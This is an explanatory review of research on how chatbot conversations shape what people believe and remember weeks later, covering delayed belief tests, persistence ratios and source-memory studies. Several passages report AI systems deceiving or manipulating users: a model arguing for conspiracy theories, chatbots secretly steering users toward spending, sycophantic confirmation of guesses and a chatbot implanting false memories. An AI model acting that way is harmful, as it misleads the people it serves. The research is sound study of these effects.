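# Measuring What People Believe Weeks After Talking to an AI

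## What a delayed belief test measures

A delayed belief test evaluates an AI system by its effect on retained belief, which is what users believe days or weeks after talking with it. Researchers have participants talk with a chatbot and later ask them, without the chatbot at hand, what they believe about the subjects that came up, how sure they are, and where they think they learned it.

Developers usually judge a chatbot with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and count how many it gets right. The count estimates output accuracy, the share of the system's statements that are correct, without using any data from users. Output accuracy matters, but users can misread, doubt or forget a correct answer, and they can believe a wrong one.

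Psychologists have long tested memory and learning after a delay, but researchers who study chatbots mostly have not. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of experiments in which language models (the systems behind chatbots) try to change people's minds, found that nearly all of them measured opinions right after the conversation. One exception was an experiment by Costello and colleagues, who had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with participants and questioned them again about 10 days and two months later. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) urge language researchers to track how users change over time instead of relying on single sessions. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a protocol for AI fact-checking tools that includes a test about 7 to 14 days after people practise with the tool.

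Trattner's test uses only new claims that resemble the earlier ones, to find out whether people's judgement in general has changed. Researchers can also ask again about the claims discussed in the conversation.

### From a chatbot's answer to a belief

A chatbot's false claim affects a user's behavior in six stages: the chatbot states it, and the user notices it, accepts it, remembers it, still believes it later and acts on it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to roast a chicken. Most of the reply is correct, but one line recommends rinsing the raw chicken under the tap to make it safer to eat. Food-safety agencies advise against this because the splashing water spreads bacteria around the kitchen.

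The chatbot has now stated the claim. The woman notices it if she reads the line and takes it in, which she may not do if she is scanning for the oven temperature. She accepts it if she then believes it. Over the next three weeks, she remembers or forgets the advice. If a researcher asks her on day 21 whether rinsing raw chicken makes it safer, and she sincerely answers yes, she still believes the claim. If she rinses her next chicken because of that belief, she has acted on it.

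The sequence is a shortened form of a model by the psychologist William McGuire. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Persuasive Space Graphics*, a study of handwashing graphics for British primary schools, lists McGuire's twelve steps. They run from exposure to a message, through attention, understanding, acceptance, storage in memory and retrieval, to a decision, an action and a new pattern of behaviour. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* describes a campaign to get American children to exercise. Its planners expected to need very high exposure before they could measure any effect on the population, because some of the audience drops out at every step.

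The losses at each step multiply. In a hypothetical example, if 80% of users notice a false line, half of those accept it, and 40% of those who accepted it still believe it three weeks later, then 16% of the users who received the line hold the false belief after three weeks. Real cases do not always follow this order. The woman can forget the conversation but keep the belief, remember the advice after she has stopped believing it, or rinse the chicken out of habit with no view about bacteria.

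### Which stage each common measure observes

| Measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Accuracy benchmark | Stated |
| Satisfaction rating | None directly |
| Survey straight after the chat | Accepted |
| Delayed survey | Still believed; also remembered, if researchers ask about it |
| Record of behaviour | Acted on |

None of these measures tests whether people notice errors, and the nearest evidence comes from surveys about their habits. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. These answers don't show whether such a person would have checked the line about the chicken. People can also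 take in a claim without noticing an error in it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for political positions. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

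Satisfaction ratings record what users think of the system. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), participants who had talked with a chatbot about a breakup gave it an average of 7.92 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, compared with 5.80 in a control group that only completed surveys in an app. A high rating may mean that the user paid attention. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* similarly notes that people's ratings of a message's effectiveness typically concern the early part of McGuire's sequence, before any change of mind. High ratings are also weak evidence that anyone learned something true, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

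A survey given right after the conversation does measure belief. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability and then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. When the assistant always argued for the wrong answer and participants never learned the right one, it persuaded them 48% of the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the unhelpful assistant only 21% of the time. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared beliefs just before and just after an AI answer and found that, in a fact-checking task, participants' ratings moved towards the ends of the scale. Both studies measured acceptance, not what the same people believed a month later.

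To measure whether a change in belief lasts, researchers have to ask the same questions again later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), participants answered the same 16-item survey of common misconceptions, on a scale from 0 to 100, before the session, right after it, 10 days later and two months later, so the researchers could compare the answers directly.

Even a delayed survey doesn't measure behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and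 neither differed reliably from zero.

### Belief, knowledge, attitude and memory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. We can believe something without thinking about it. In the entry's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter when a video about molluscs comes on. Kai still believed it during those days. A delayed survey, like the video, prompts people to express a belief they already hold. But it relies on their being willing to answer honestly, and the entry's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong is a case where someone would not be.

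Most surveys ask for a degree of confidence, often from 0 to 100, and the average doesn't show how belief is spread across people. A 12-point rise in the average can mean that everyone became slightly more confident, or that 12 people in 100 went from complete disbelief to certainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) says that, on the traditional account, a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they have a proper justification for believing it. A lucky guess about a coin toss therefore does not count. The entry also describes a weaker everyday sense. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria wants the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Tests of what people learned from a chatbot use this weaker sense, in which knowledge is a true belief that a test can mark right. A person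 can therefore gain a belief from a chatbot without gaining knowledge, as the woman with the chicken did. A correct answer does not guarantee belief either. The entry discusses Albert, who gets a run of history questions right while thinking that he is only guessing. A test could identify such a case by asking how confident he is after each answer.

Philosophers count belief as a kind of attitude, but psychologists use the word "attitude" for something else. The Stanford Graduate School of Business defines attitudes as the general and relatively enduring evaluations people have of other people, objects or ideas. An attitude in this sense is for or against something, and it can't be scored as correct or incorrect. Beliefs can change without attitudes changing much. For example, a fact-check may correct what a voter believes about a politician's statement while barely changing the voter's opinion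 of the politician. Many of the longest follow-ups of AI conversations measured agreement with policies, so they are indirect evidence about factual beliefs.

Remembering that a chatbot said something is also different from believing it. *Unringing the bell* recounts the case of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child. He learned as an adult that she had invented the story. He stopped believing it but kept a vivid picture of the attack. Other people are convinced that an event happened but don't clearly remember it. *Debriefing works* reports that people given a false suggestion that a certain food once made them ill were more likely to change their behaviour if they believed the suggestion than if they simply remembered it. Researchers therefore do well to ask about belief and memory separately.

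AI systems can affect memory as well as belief. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that interviewed witnesses for 10 to 20 minutes misled 36.4% of them and produced about three times as many false memories as the control condition. These witnesses misremembered the event itself, adding misleading details from the conversation to their accounts of what they had seen.

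### Immediate effects, delayed effects and the persistence ratio

People who choose to ask a chatbot about food safety may differ from people who do not, for example in age or in how much they cook. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which participants have the AI conversation. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their beliefs later differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation, as long as dropout before the later test has not made the groups dissimilar.

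The comparison condition is what the other participants did instead of having the conversation being tested. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, they chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* had two comparison groups, one that had a neutral AI conversation and one that read a textbook. An effect measured against a textbook is the AI's advantage over reading, while an effect measured against an unrelated chat is closer to the conversation's whole influence.

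The retention interval is the time between the conversation and the later test. The immediate effect is the difference between the AI group and the comparison group right after the conversation, and the delayed effect is the same difference after the retention interval. Imagine a study of the chicken claim, in which participants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that rinsing makes the meat safer:

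| Average belief | AI group | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Four weeks later | 56 | 51 | 5 |

The persistence ratio is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, here 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. Both effects are measured against the comparison group, so changes in that group also alter the ratio. Between the two tests, belief fell by 6 points in the AI group and rose by 1 point in the comparison group, perhaps because of something in the news. The effect of the conversation therefore shrank by 7 points, from 12 to 5.

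A ratio of 42% means that 42% of the immediate effect remained, not that 42% of the participants still hold the belief. The ratio doesn't show how large the immediate effect was, and it becomes unstable when that effect is small. Measured ratios vary widely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on British participants' political opinions remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after 5 to 10 months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had dropped to 1.9, which they reported as 14% of the original.

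Studies use different scales, so an effect of 2 points out of 10 cannot be compared directly with one of 12 out of 100. Researchers therefore often divide an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is a standardised effect size, usually written *d*. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, the two groups' recommendation ratings differed by 2.12 points, with standard deviations of 2.14 and 2.42. Dividing 2.12 by the combined standard deviation of about 2.3 gives a *d* of 0.92. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user's rating was higher than roughly 82% of those in the control group. The opinion changes in the second petition experiment were much smaller, at 0.15 standard deviations for support of the petition and 0.18 for support of the organisation behind it.

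Standardised effects depend on how much participants' answers vary. With a standard deviation of 30, the 12-point effect in the chicken study is 0.40. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 20, it would be 0.60, although belief moved by the same amount. A change in the standard deviation over time can also distort a persistence ratio. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 right after the conversation and 25 four weeks later, the two effects would be 0.40 and 0.20, and the ratio would be 50% instead of 42%. Using one standard deviation for both time points avoids this distortion.

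## Why an accurate answer does not settle what users come to believe

Developers and regulators both emphasize output accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal study of AI errors, finds this emphasis in launch announcements from OpenAI and Google and in guidance from European data protection authorities. The argument for also measuring retained belief is that when a chatbot informs or advises someone, most of the harm or benefit comes from what that person then believes and does. Those beliefs depend on emphasis, tone, warnings and memory as well as on whether the answer was correct. The more accurate of two systems can therefore leave its users with less accurate beliefs weeks later.

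### Harm and benefit depend on what users do with an answer

An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The error could cost him money only if he believed it and paid the full fare. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue more generally in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that an evaluator has to know whether people notice AI errors, believe them, correct them or pass them on to know the errors' impact.

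A test of users' beliefs would miss harms that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files. Li, Yi and Chen also describe a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered his children. He knew this was false, but such a story can still distress the person it concerns.

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer accuracy tests. They can ask every new version of a model the same questions, compare the scores and fix the errors. A delayed test needs paid participants and weeks of waiting, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Schwartz and Waters accept that standing panels of participants are expensive and propose that organisations share them. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, would match the evidence to the product, so that a tool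 for one isolated task needs less testing than a personal adviser people consult for months. Expense and delay are good reasons to run delayed tests sparingly, but they don't make accuracy a good predictor of the results.

A developer controls which facts its system puts first, how confident it sounds and whether it adds a warning, and all of these can affect what users believe. The related objection that a developer controls what its system states but not what users make of it is therefore only partly true.

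### Accurate statements can leave people with wrong beliefs

*JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models slant accurate facts, draws on older research showing that people can mislead each other without saying anything false, through how they select, emphasise and order facts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested one form of selection in an experiment with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence.

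In one condition, the chatbot was instructed to choose sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the rule but doesn't help in finding it. Only 8.4% of these participants discovered the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received even numbers from a random list. Participants who used an unmodified version of GPT-5.1 did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm guesses. They became more confident, but only 5.9% found the rule.

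Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why this happens even to people who reason well. Suppose a person gives each possible rule *h* a probability after seeing the first sequence, *d₀*, and picks a guess in proportion to those probabilities. The chatbot then supplies a second sequence, *d₁*, drawn from those the guess would produce. The person takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Averaged over all the guesses and sequences that could come up, the new probabilities equal the old ones:

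E[*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*)] = *p*(*h* | *d₀*)

If 30% of people would have guessed the right rule before the exchange, 30% would still guess it afterwards. But each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess, so they become more confident in it, whether or not it is right.

The experiment used an abstract puzzle that took most people about five minutes. The confidence results are also less reliable than the discovery rates, because 16.1% of the random-list group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

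Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used real topics in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and in one condition GPT-4o argued for it. When the model was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. In a further study with new participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its checkable claims that an automated fact-checker rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief still rose by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The remaining false claims may explain part of that rise.

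The same result is also good evidence that accuracy matters, since a simple instruction to be truthful removed more than half of the harmful effect. Accuracy checks would also have caught most of the misleading conversations in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, where the human and AI persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. That count is rough, because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. The questions also had definite answers, and it is hard to argue for a wrong answer in science or logic without saying something false. Someone giving advice about a job offer or a family quarrel can mislead much more easily using only true statements.

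Among the 304 participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest overall changes in belief. Very confident responses shifted the strength of people's beliefs but were less likely to make them switch sides. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misread which side the AI was on. A reader who misunderstands a correct answer can therefore move towards the wrong belief.

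The same paper cites an earlier finding that users were more likely to check an answer when it included an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". But that effect occurs while people are reading, and they may later forget the warning and remember the claim.

Greater accuracy could make the remaining errors more dangerous. Li, Yi and Chen argue that people check a system less as it seems more authoritative. If a developer halved the number of errors but users became twice as likely to accept each one, users would accept as many errors as before. Li, Yi and Chen argue for this effect rather than measure it, and they don't oppose making systems more accurate.

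### An example in which the ranking reverses

Two hypothetical systems each give users 100 claims. System A states its errors as confidently as everything else. System B makes twice as many errors but flags each one as uncertain.

| Per 100 claims | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5 | 10, all flagged |
| Share of errors that users accept | 60% | 20% |
| Share of accepted errors that users retain | 70% | 50% |
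| False beliefs retained | 2.1 | 1.0 |

For System A the calculation is 5 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 2.1, and for System B it is 10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1.0. System A is more accurate (95% versus 90%) but leaves its users with about twice as many false beliefs.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. The example treats every error as equally harmful, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong release date for a film. It also assumes that nobody comes to believe a claim they rejected at first. Users reject eight of System B's ten errors. If about 14% of those later came to seem true, and none of System A's rejected errors did, the two systems would be level again. This shift from rejection to belief would be a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence after people have discounted it.

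The example also leaves out true beliefs. Suppose users accept and retain unflagged true claims at the same rates as System A's errors, and so end up believing 42% of them. System A then leaves users with 39.9 true beliefs and System B with 37.8, so System B produces 1.1 fewer false beliefs but also 2.1 fewer true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the subject.

A real system would do worse than this because it can only flag low-confidence claims, and some of those will be true. If System B also flagged ten true claims, and users treated them like its flagged errors, it would leave users with only 34.6 true beliefs. That would be a loss of 5.3 true beliefs to avoid 1.1 false ones. A developer could always reduce false beliefs by making users doubt everything, so a delayed test has to ask about true claims as well as false ones.

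### Predicting beliefs from the transcript

Predicting beliefs from the text of a conversation would spare researchers much of the expense of testing people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is possible with 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the chatbot had secret instructions to steer the user, for instance towards spending money or relying more on AI. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

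The researchers then had GPT-4o score the transcripts using existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception. A rating of the chatbot's truthfulness had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved (0.004). Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a reliable correlation, and it was weak (0.14). Shen and colleagues point out that the methods were designed to detect tactics, not to predict their effects. A truthfulness rating is also not a fact-check, so the result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to belief.

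Language models asked directly to predict each participant's final rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But even GPT-4o, the best of them, was off by about 14 points on average when it was given the conversation and the participant's first rating. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have been only slightly less accurate.

Shen and colleagues measured belief only on the spot, with no follow-up hours, days or weeks later. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether participants had really changed their minds or were briefly going along with the chatbot.

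### Proposals for longer-term measurement

Several groups called in 2026 for evaluations of more than single answers, but only one of the main proposals is already a working instrument. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten models in 48,540 conversations on 809 metrics, such as whether a chatbot encourages students to reason for themselves. One language model plays the user for six turns, and another grades the chatbot's behaviour. The grader agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Automating both roles makes ImpactBench almost as repeatable as an accuracy benchmark, but it means no human user takes part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe its metrics as proxies for effects on people and say its conversations can't represent longer-term processes such as belief change.

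The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which Schwartz and Waters describe, is building an instrument in which panels of participants will use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what they did with the output. The forum will turn these reports into published indicators, and it plans to repeat the studies over time to look for longer-term effects. It has not yet settled the formulas for its indicators, and it intends to score the AI system without directly measuring individual participants. To find out whether a person still believes a claim from an earlier conversation, it would need to link that person's answers from the time of the conversation to their later ones.

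The other proposals are research agendas. Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, call for measures of how people change, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects. Their example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may reflect curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of serious trouble, and a test of one session can't distinguish the two.

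In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how well a system supports its users' thinking, emotions and decisions. They give examples of technically correct answers that fail to do this, such as an authoritative reply that discourages a manager with an ambiguous problem from seeking other views. They suggest using expert panels, automated graders and questionnaires over time, but say they are not offering a benchmark.

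Li, Jiang and Liu start from research on social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps a person's view of the world narrow. They want providers of AI companions and advisers to state which groups they studied and for how long. Trattner's protocol is more specific than these agendas, but it covers only new claims.

### Other causes, persuasion and privacy

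People also pick up beliefs from friends, news and their own experience. Li, Jiang and Liu give the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be adding to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. They also discuss a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The chatbot versions assigned to participants had no significant effects on the outcomes measured, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, this result doesn't show whether heavier use did any harm.

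Random assignment lets a trial separate a chatbot's effect from outside influences. But over several weeks, those influences make people's answers more varied, so researchers need more participants to detect the same effect. A trial of volunteers also can't establish how much of a change in public opinion is due to chatbots.

A more serious objection is that scoring a developer on its users' beliefs gives it a reason to make its system more persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues would use long-term measures of users, such as signs that they are losing skills, as a reward in training a model. If a developer did the same with retained belief, training would favour whatever made users keep the desired beliefs, including flattery, false certainty and emotional pressure. Even if all those beliefs were true, users would have had less chance to judge the evidence for themselves.

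Users might not object when an AI argues for a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants gave the AI that did so 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the AI that argued against one. They also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger.

The best protection is to keep the test out of training. Schwartz and Waters want FRAME's indicators to support learning instead of becoming new targets for developers to optimise. Outside evaluators can also choose claims the developer hasn't seen and check whether users get better at judging new claims, which is harder to achieve by pressing particular beliefs on them. Developers would still have some incentive to optimise for the test, because they gain from a good published score. Accuracy benchmarks can distort training too, but a system can raise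 its accuracy score without changing what users believe.

Asking people what they believe also intrudes on them, especially when the subject is health, politics or religion. But a survey of volunteers about a short list of claims collects far less data than a system that monitors everyone's conversations for signs of changing beliefs. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that concern about long-term harm must not justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data and keeping it briefly. Mitchell and colleagues favour asking for consent again as a study goes on. They also caution that researchers can misjudge people's states of mind from their messages, since a user who doesn't mention a problem may still have it. For a test of belief, asking directly is more open and more reliable than guessing from chat logs.

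### Which measure suits which use

Accuracy is the right measure for comparing versions of a model, for finding claims that need fixing, and for systems whose output goes straight into other software. It works best where questions have clear answers, and Economides and colleagues also accept that evaluators can rely more on accuracy in such settings. But *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a system can pass tests of its output without anyone learning whether users can identify its limitations or contest what it produces.

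A belief test given right after the conversation is useful for early design decisions. Within a day, a developer can learn whether readers understand an answer or pay attention to a warning, and can use the results to choose which versions deserve a longer trial.

A delayed test is worth running when a developer or a public body wants to claim that a product leaves people better informed, as with a tutor, a health information service or an adviser that people consult regularly. A company that claims only that its new model makes fewer errors doesn't need one. On questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a policy is fair, a delayed test can measure how much the system changed users' views, but not whether the change was an improvement.

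## How people lose track of where a claim came from

People tend to remember a message better than its source. As a result, many can't say where they learned something they believe, or they name the wrong source. Psychologists usually explain such errors with the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993.

### Working out where a memory came from

According to the framework, memories are not labeled with their source, so people infer it from the details they remember and their expectations about different sources. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio, not television.

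In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell describe how people judge where a memory came from. Memories of imagined events usually contain fewer sights and sounds than memories of real ones, and more traces of the effort of thinking. But the two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People mostly judge the source quickly and without deliberation, but they may search for more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone might clearly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town at the time. Errors become more common when people are distracted, have little time to answer, or must distinguish between similar sources. Right and wrong answers come from the same process, so a wrong one can be just as convincing.

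When people remember nothing that helps them identify a claim's source, they go by plausibility. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 claims about invented brands, each labelled as either an advertisement or a press release from an independent testing institute. After about ten minutes of memorising digits, the students took a surprise test. When they no longer remembered the labels, they tended to attribute less credible claims to advertising, whatever the actual label.

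Assuming that absurd claims came from advertisements and sensible ones from better sources works well as long as advertisements really are less credible. If people treat chatbots the same way, they will attribute absurd claims to the chatbot and sensible ones to a more credible source. They would then have the most trouble connecting the chatbot with its plausible errors, which are the ones they are most likely to believe.

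People also remember some sources better than others. Bell and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which one speaker always told the truth, one always lied and one told the truth half the time. Participants remembered the honest speaker and the liar better than the third, whose identity was no help in judging whether a statement was true. A user who thinks of chatbots as sometimes right and sometimes wrong may therefore have little reason to remember that a claim came from one.

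### Forgetting the source, confusing it and taking the credit

Suppose the woman who asked about roasting a chicken still believes, three weeks later, that rinsing the meat makes it safer. If she has no idea where she learned this, she has forgotten the source. If she says she read it in a cookbook, her error is called source confusion. If she thinks she worked it out herself, psychologists call it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) gives the example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it.

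The difference between forgetting and confusion matters in a survey. Someone who has forgotten a claim's source can say so, and may be cautious about the claim as a result, while someone who has confused it with another source gives a definite but wrong answer. If a survey offers only "the chatbot" and "a book", people who have forgotten must guess, and researchers can't tell their wrong guesses from real confusion.

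People are more likely to later claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on improving it. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises research by Stark and colleagues that found this effect even when the test required participants to think about whose idea it was. Imagining the idea didn't have the same effect. Chatbot users often do something similar to improving another person's idea when they ask for suggestions and then adapt them.

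A person can also mistake something they heard for something they saw, as the witnesses misled by a chatbot did. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

### The AI Memory Gap experiment

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember which parts of their work they produced with a chatbot. The 184 participants were adults in Britain and the United States, and about three quarters used AI tools at least several times a week.

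In the first session, each participant received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with five ideas for each problem, in a few keywords, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. At both stages, participants alternated between working alone and using a chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini. With the chatbot, they could paste its text and delete parts of it, but they couldn't type their own.

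About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 new sentences. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about writing the sentence. They rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 100. The researchers had not told them to expect a memory test, and fewer than one in ten guessed what it would be about.

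These are the estimates from the researchers' statistical models for each way of working:

| Idea | Sentence | Recognised the sentence | Right about who had the idea | Confidence about the idea | Right about who wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 97.6% | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 97.3% | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
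| With AI | With AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Participants did worst when they had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea. They correctly identified the source of these ideas only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when participants worked entirely alone. The odds fell from about 12 to 1 in favour of being right to about 0.6 to 1.

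This probably happened because participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas, so they inferred who had the idea from who seemed to have written the sentence. As a rough check, the table shows that the share of answers crediting the idea to AI rose on average by about 37 percentage points when the chatbot had supplied the idea, and by about 35 points when it had written the sentence, even though the sentence's author was irrelevant to the question. More than half of the participants also said that writing style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, could help them decide.

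Participants' confidence was a poor guide to these errors. When they had done everything alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about the idea than in incorrect ones. When they had used the chatbot for only one of the two stages, the difference was less than 2 points and could have been due to chance. At the end, they overestimated how many answers they had got right, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

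Zindulka and colleagues compared creating something with copying it from a chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show that chatbots are worse for source memory than other sources. People generally recognise what they produce themselves better than what they read, and participants who copied ideas from a colleague or a website might have done just as badly. The study also tested memory after only one delay, so it doesn't show how quickly people lose track of the source.

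### Separating memory from guessing

A person who remembers nothing about a source will still guess right half the time if there are two options. To estimate how much participants remembered, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into a sequence of steps, each with a probability.

Participants recognised a sentence from the earlier session with an estimated probability of 0.86. A participant who recognises a sentence then remembers its source with probability *s*. If they don't remember, they guess "AI" with probability *β* and "on my own" otherwise. For ideas, *s* was 0.39 and *β* was 0.43, so participants who guessed were slightly more likely to say an idea was their own.

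A participant can credit a recognised AI idea to AI in two ways, by remembering its source or by forgetting it and guessing correctly:

*s* + (1 − *s*)*β* = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.65

They can credit one of their own ideas to AI only by forgetting its source and guessing wrongly:

(1 − *s*)*β* = 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.26

According to the model, participants credited themselves with about 35% of the AI ideas they recognised and credited AI with about 26% of their own.

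Guessing adds the same amount to both formulas, so subtracting the second from the first leaves *s*. A researcher can therefore calculate source memory from how often people answer "AI" for each kind of item, here 0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39. Answers about AI items alone would not be enough, since people who remember no sources and guess "AI" 65% of the time would also produce the 65% figure.

For the sentences, which participants saw again word for word, *s* was higher, at 0.62. The guesses also leaned the other way, toward AI, with a *β* of 0.60. By the same formulas, participants would attribute to AI 85% of the sentences written with AI and 23% of those written alone.

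The model treats every old sentence that participants said they remembered as one they had recognised. But they also said they remembered more than a quarter of the new sentences, so some of their correct answers were probably luck. If they said yes to 29% of the old sentences they had forgotten, which is the model's estimate for new ones, they would have truly recognised 80% of the old sentences instead of 86%, and source memory for those ideas would be 0.42 instead of 0.39. The 65% and 26% would not change, because they describe everything participants said they remembered.

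A larger problem is that the model assumes people have the same guessing tendency for every idea. With a *β* of 0.43, it can't predict that people credit AI with fewer than 43% of its ideas, yet the estimate was 37.7% when people had written the sentence themselves. People apparently guess differently depending on the text in front of them. Averaging across the table gives 58% and 22% instead of the model's 65% and 26%. Zindulka and colleagues also report that the model fails to reproduce some patterns in the data, and they advise reading its estimates as averages.

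### Memory for facts from a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether participants remembered the source of ideas and sentences they had helped to produce. A delayed belief test is mostly about facts, and researchers have published very little on whether people remember which facts they learned from a chatbot.

The closest evidence comes from *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), in which 774 German adults each read one of three short texts about nutrition that ChatGPT had written and a nutritional scientist had checked. For about half of them, a note below the text named ChatGPT as the author. Participants rated the text, drafted a message to a friend about it and then answered whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of the 383 people who had received the note, 159 (41.5%) said yes, and only 135 (35%)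 correctly named ChatGPT or AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to get it right.

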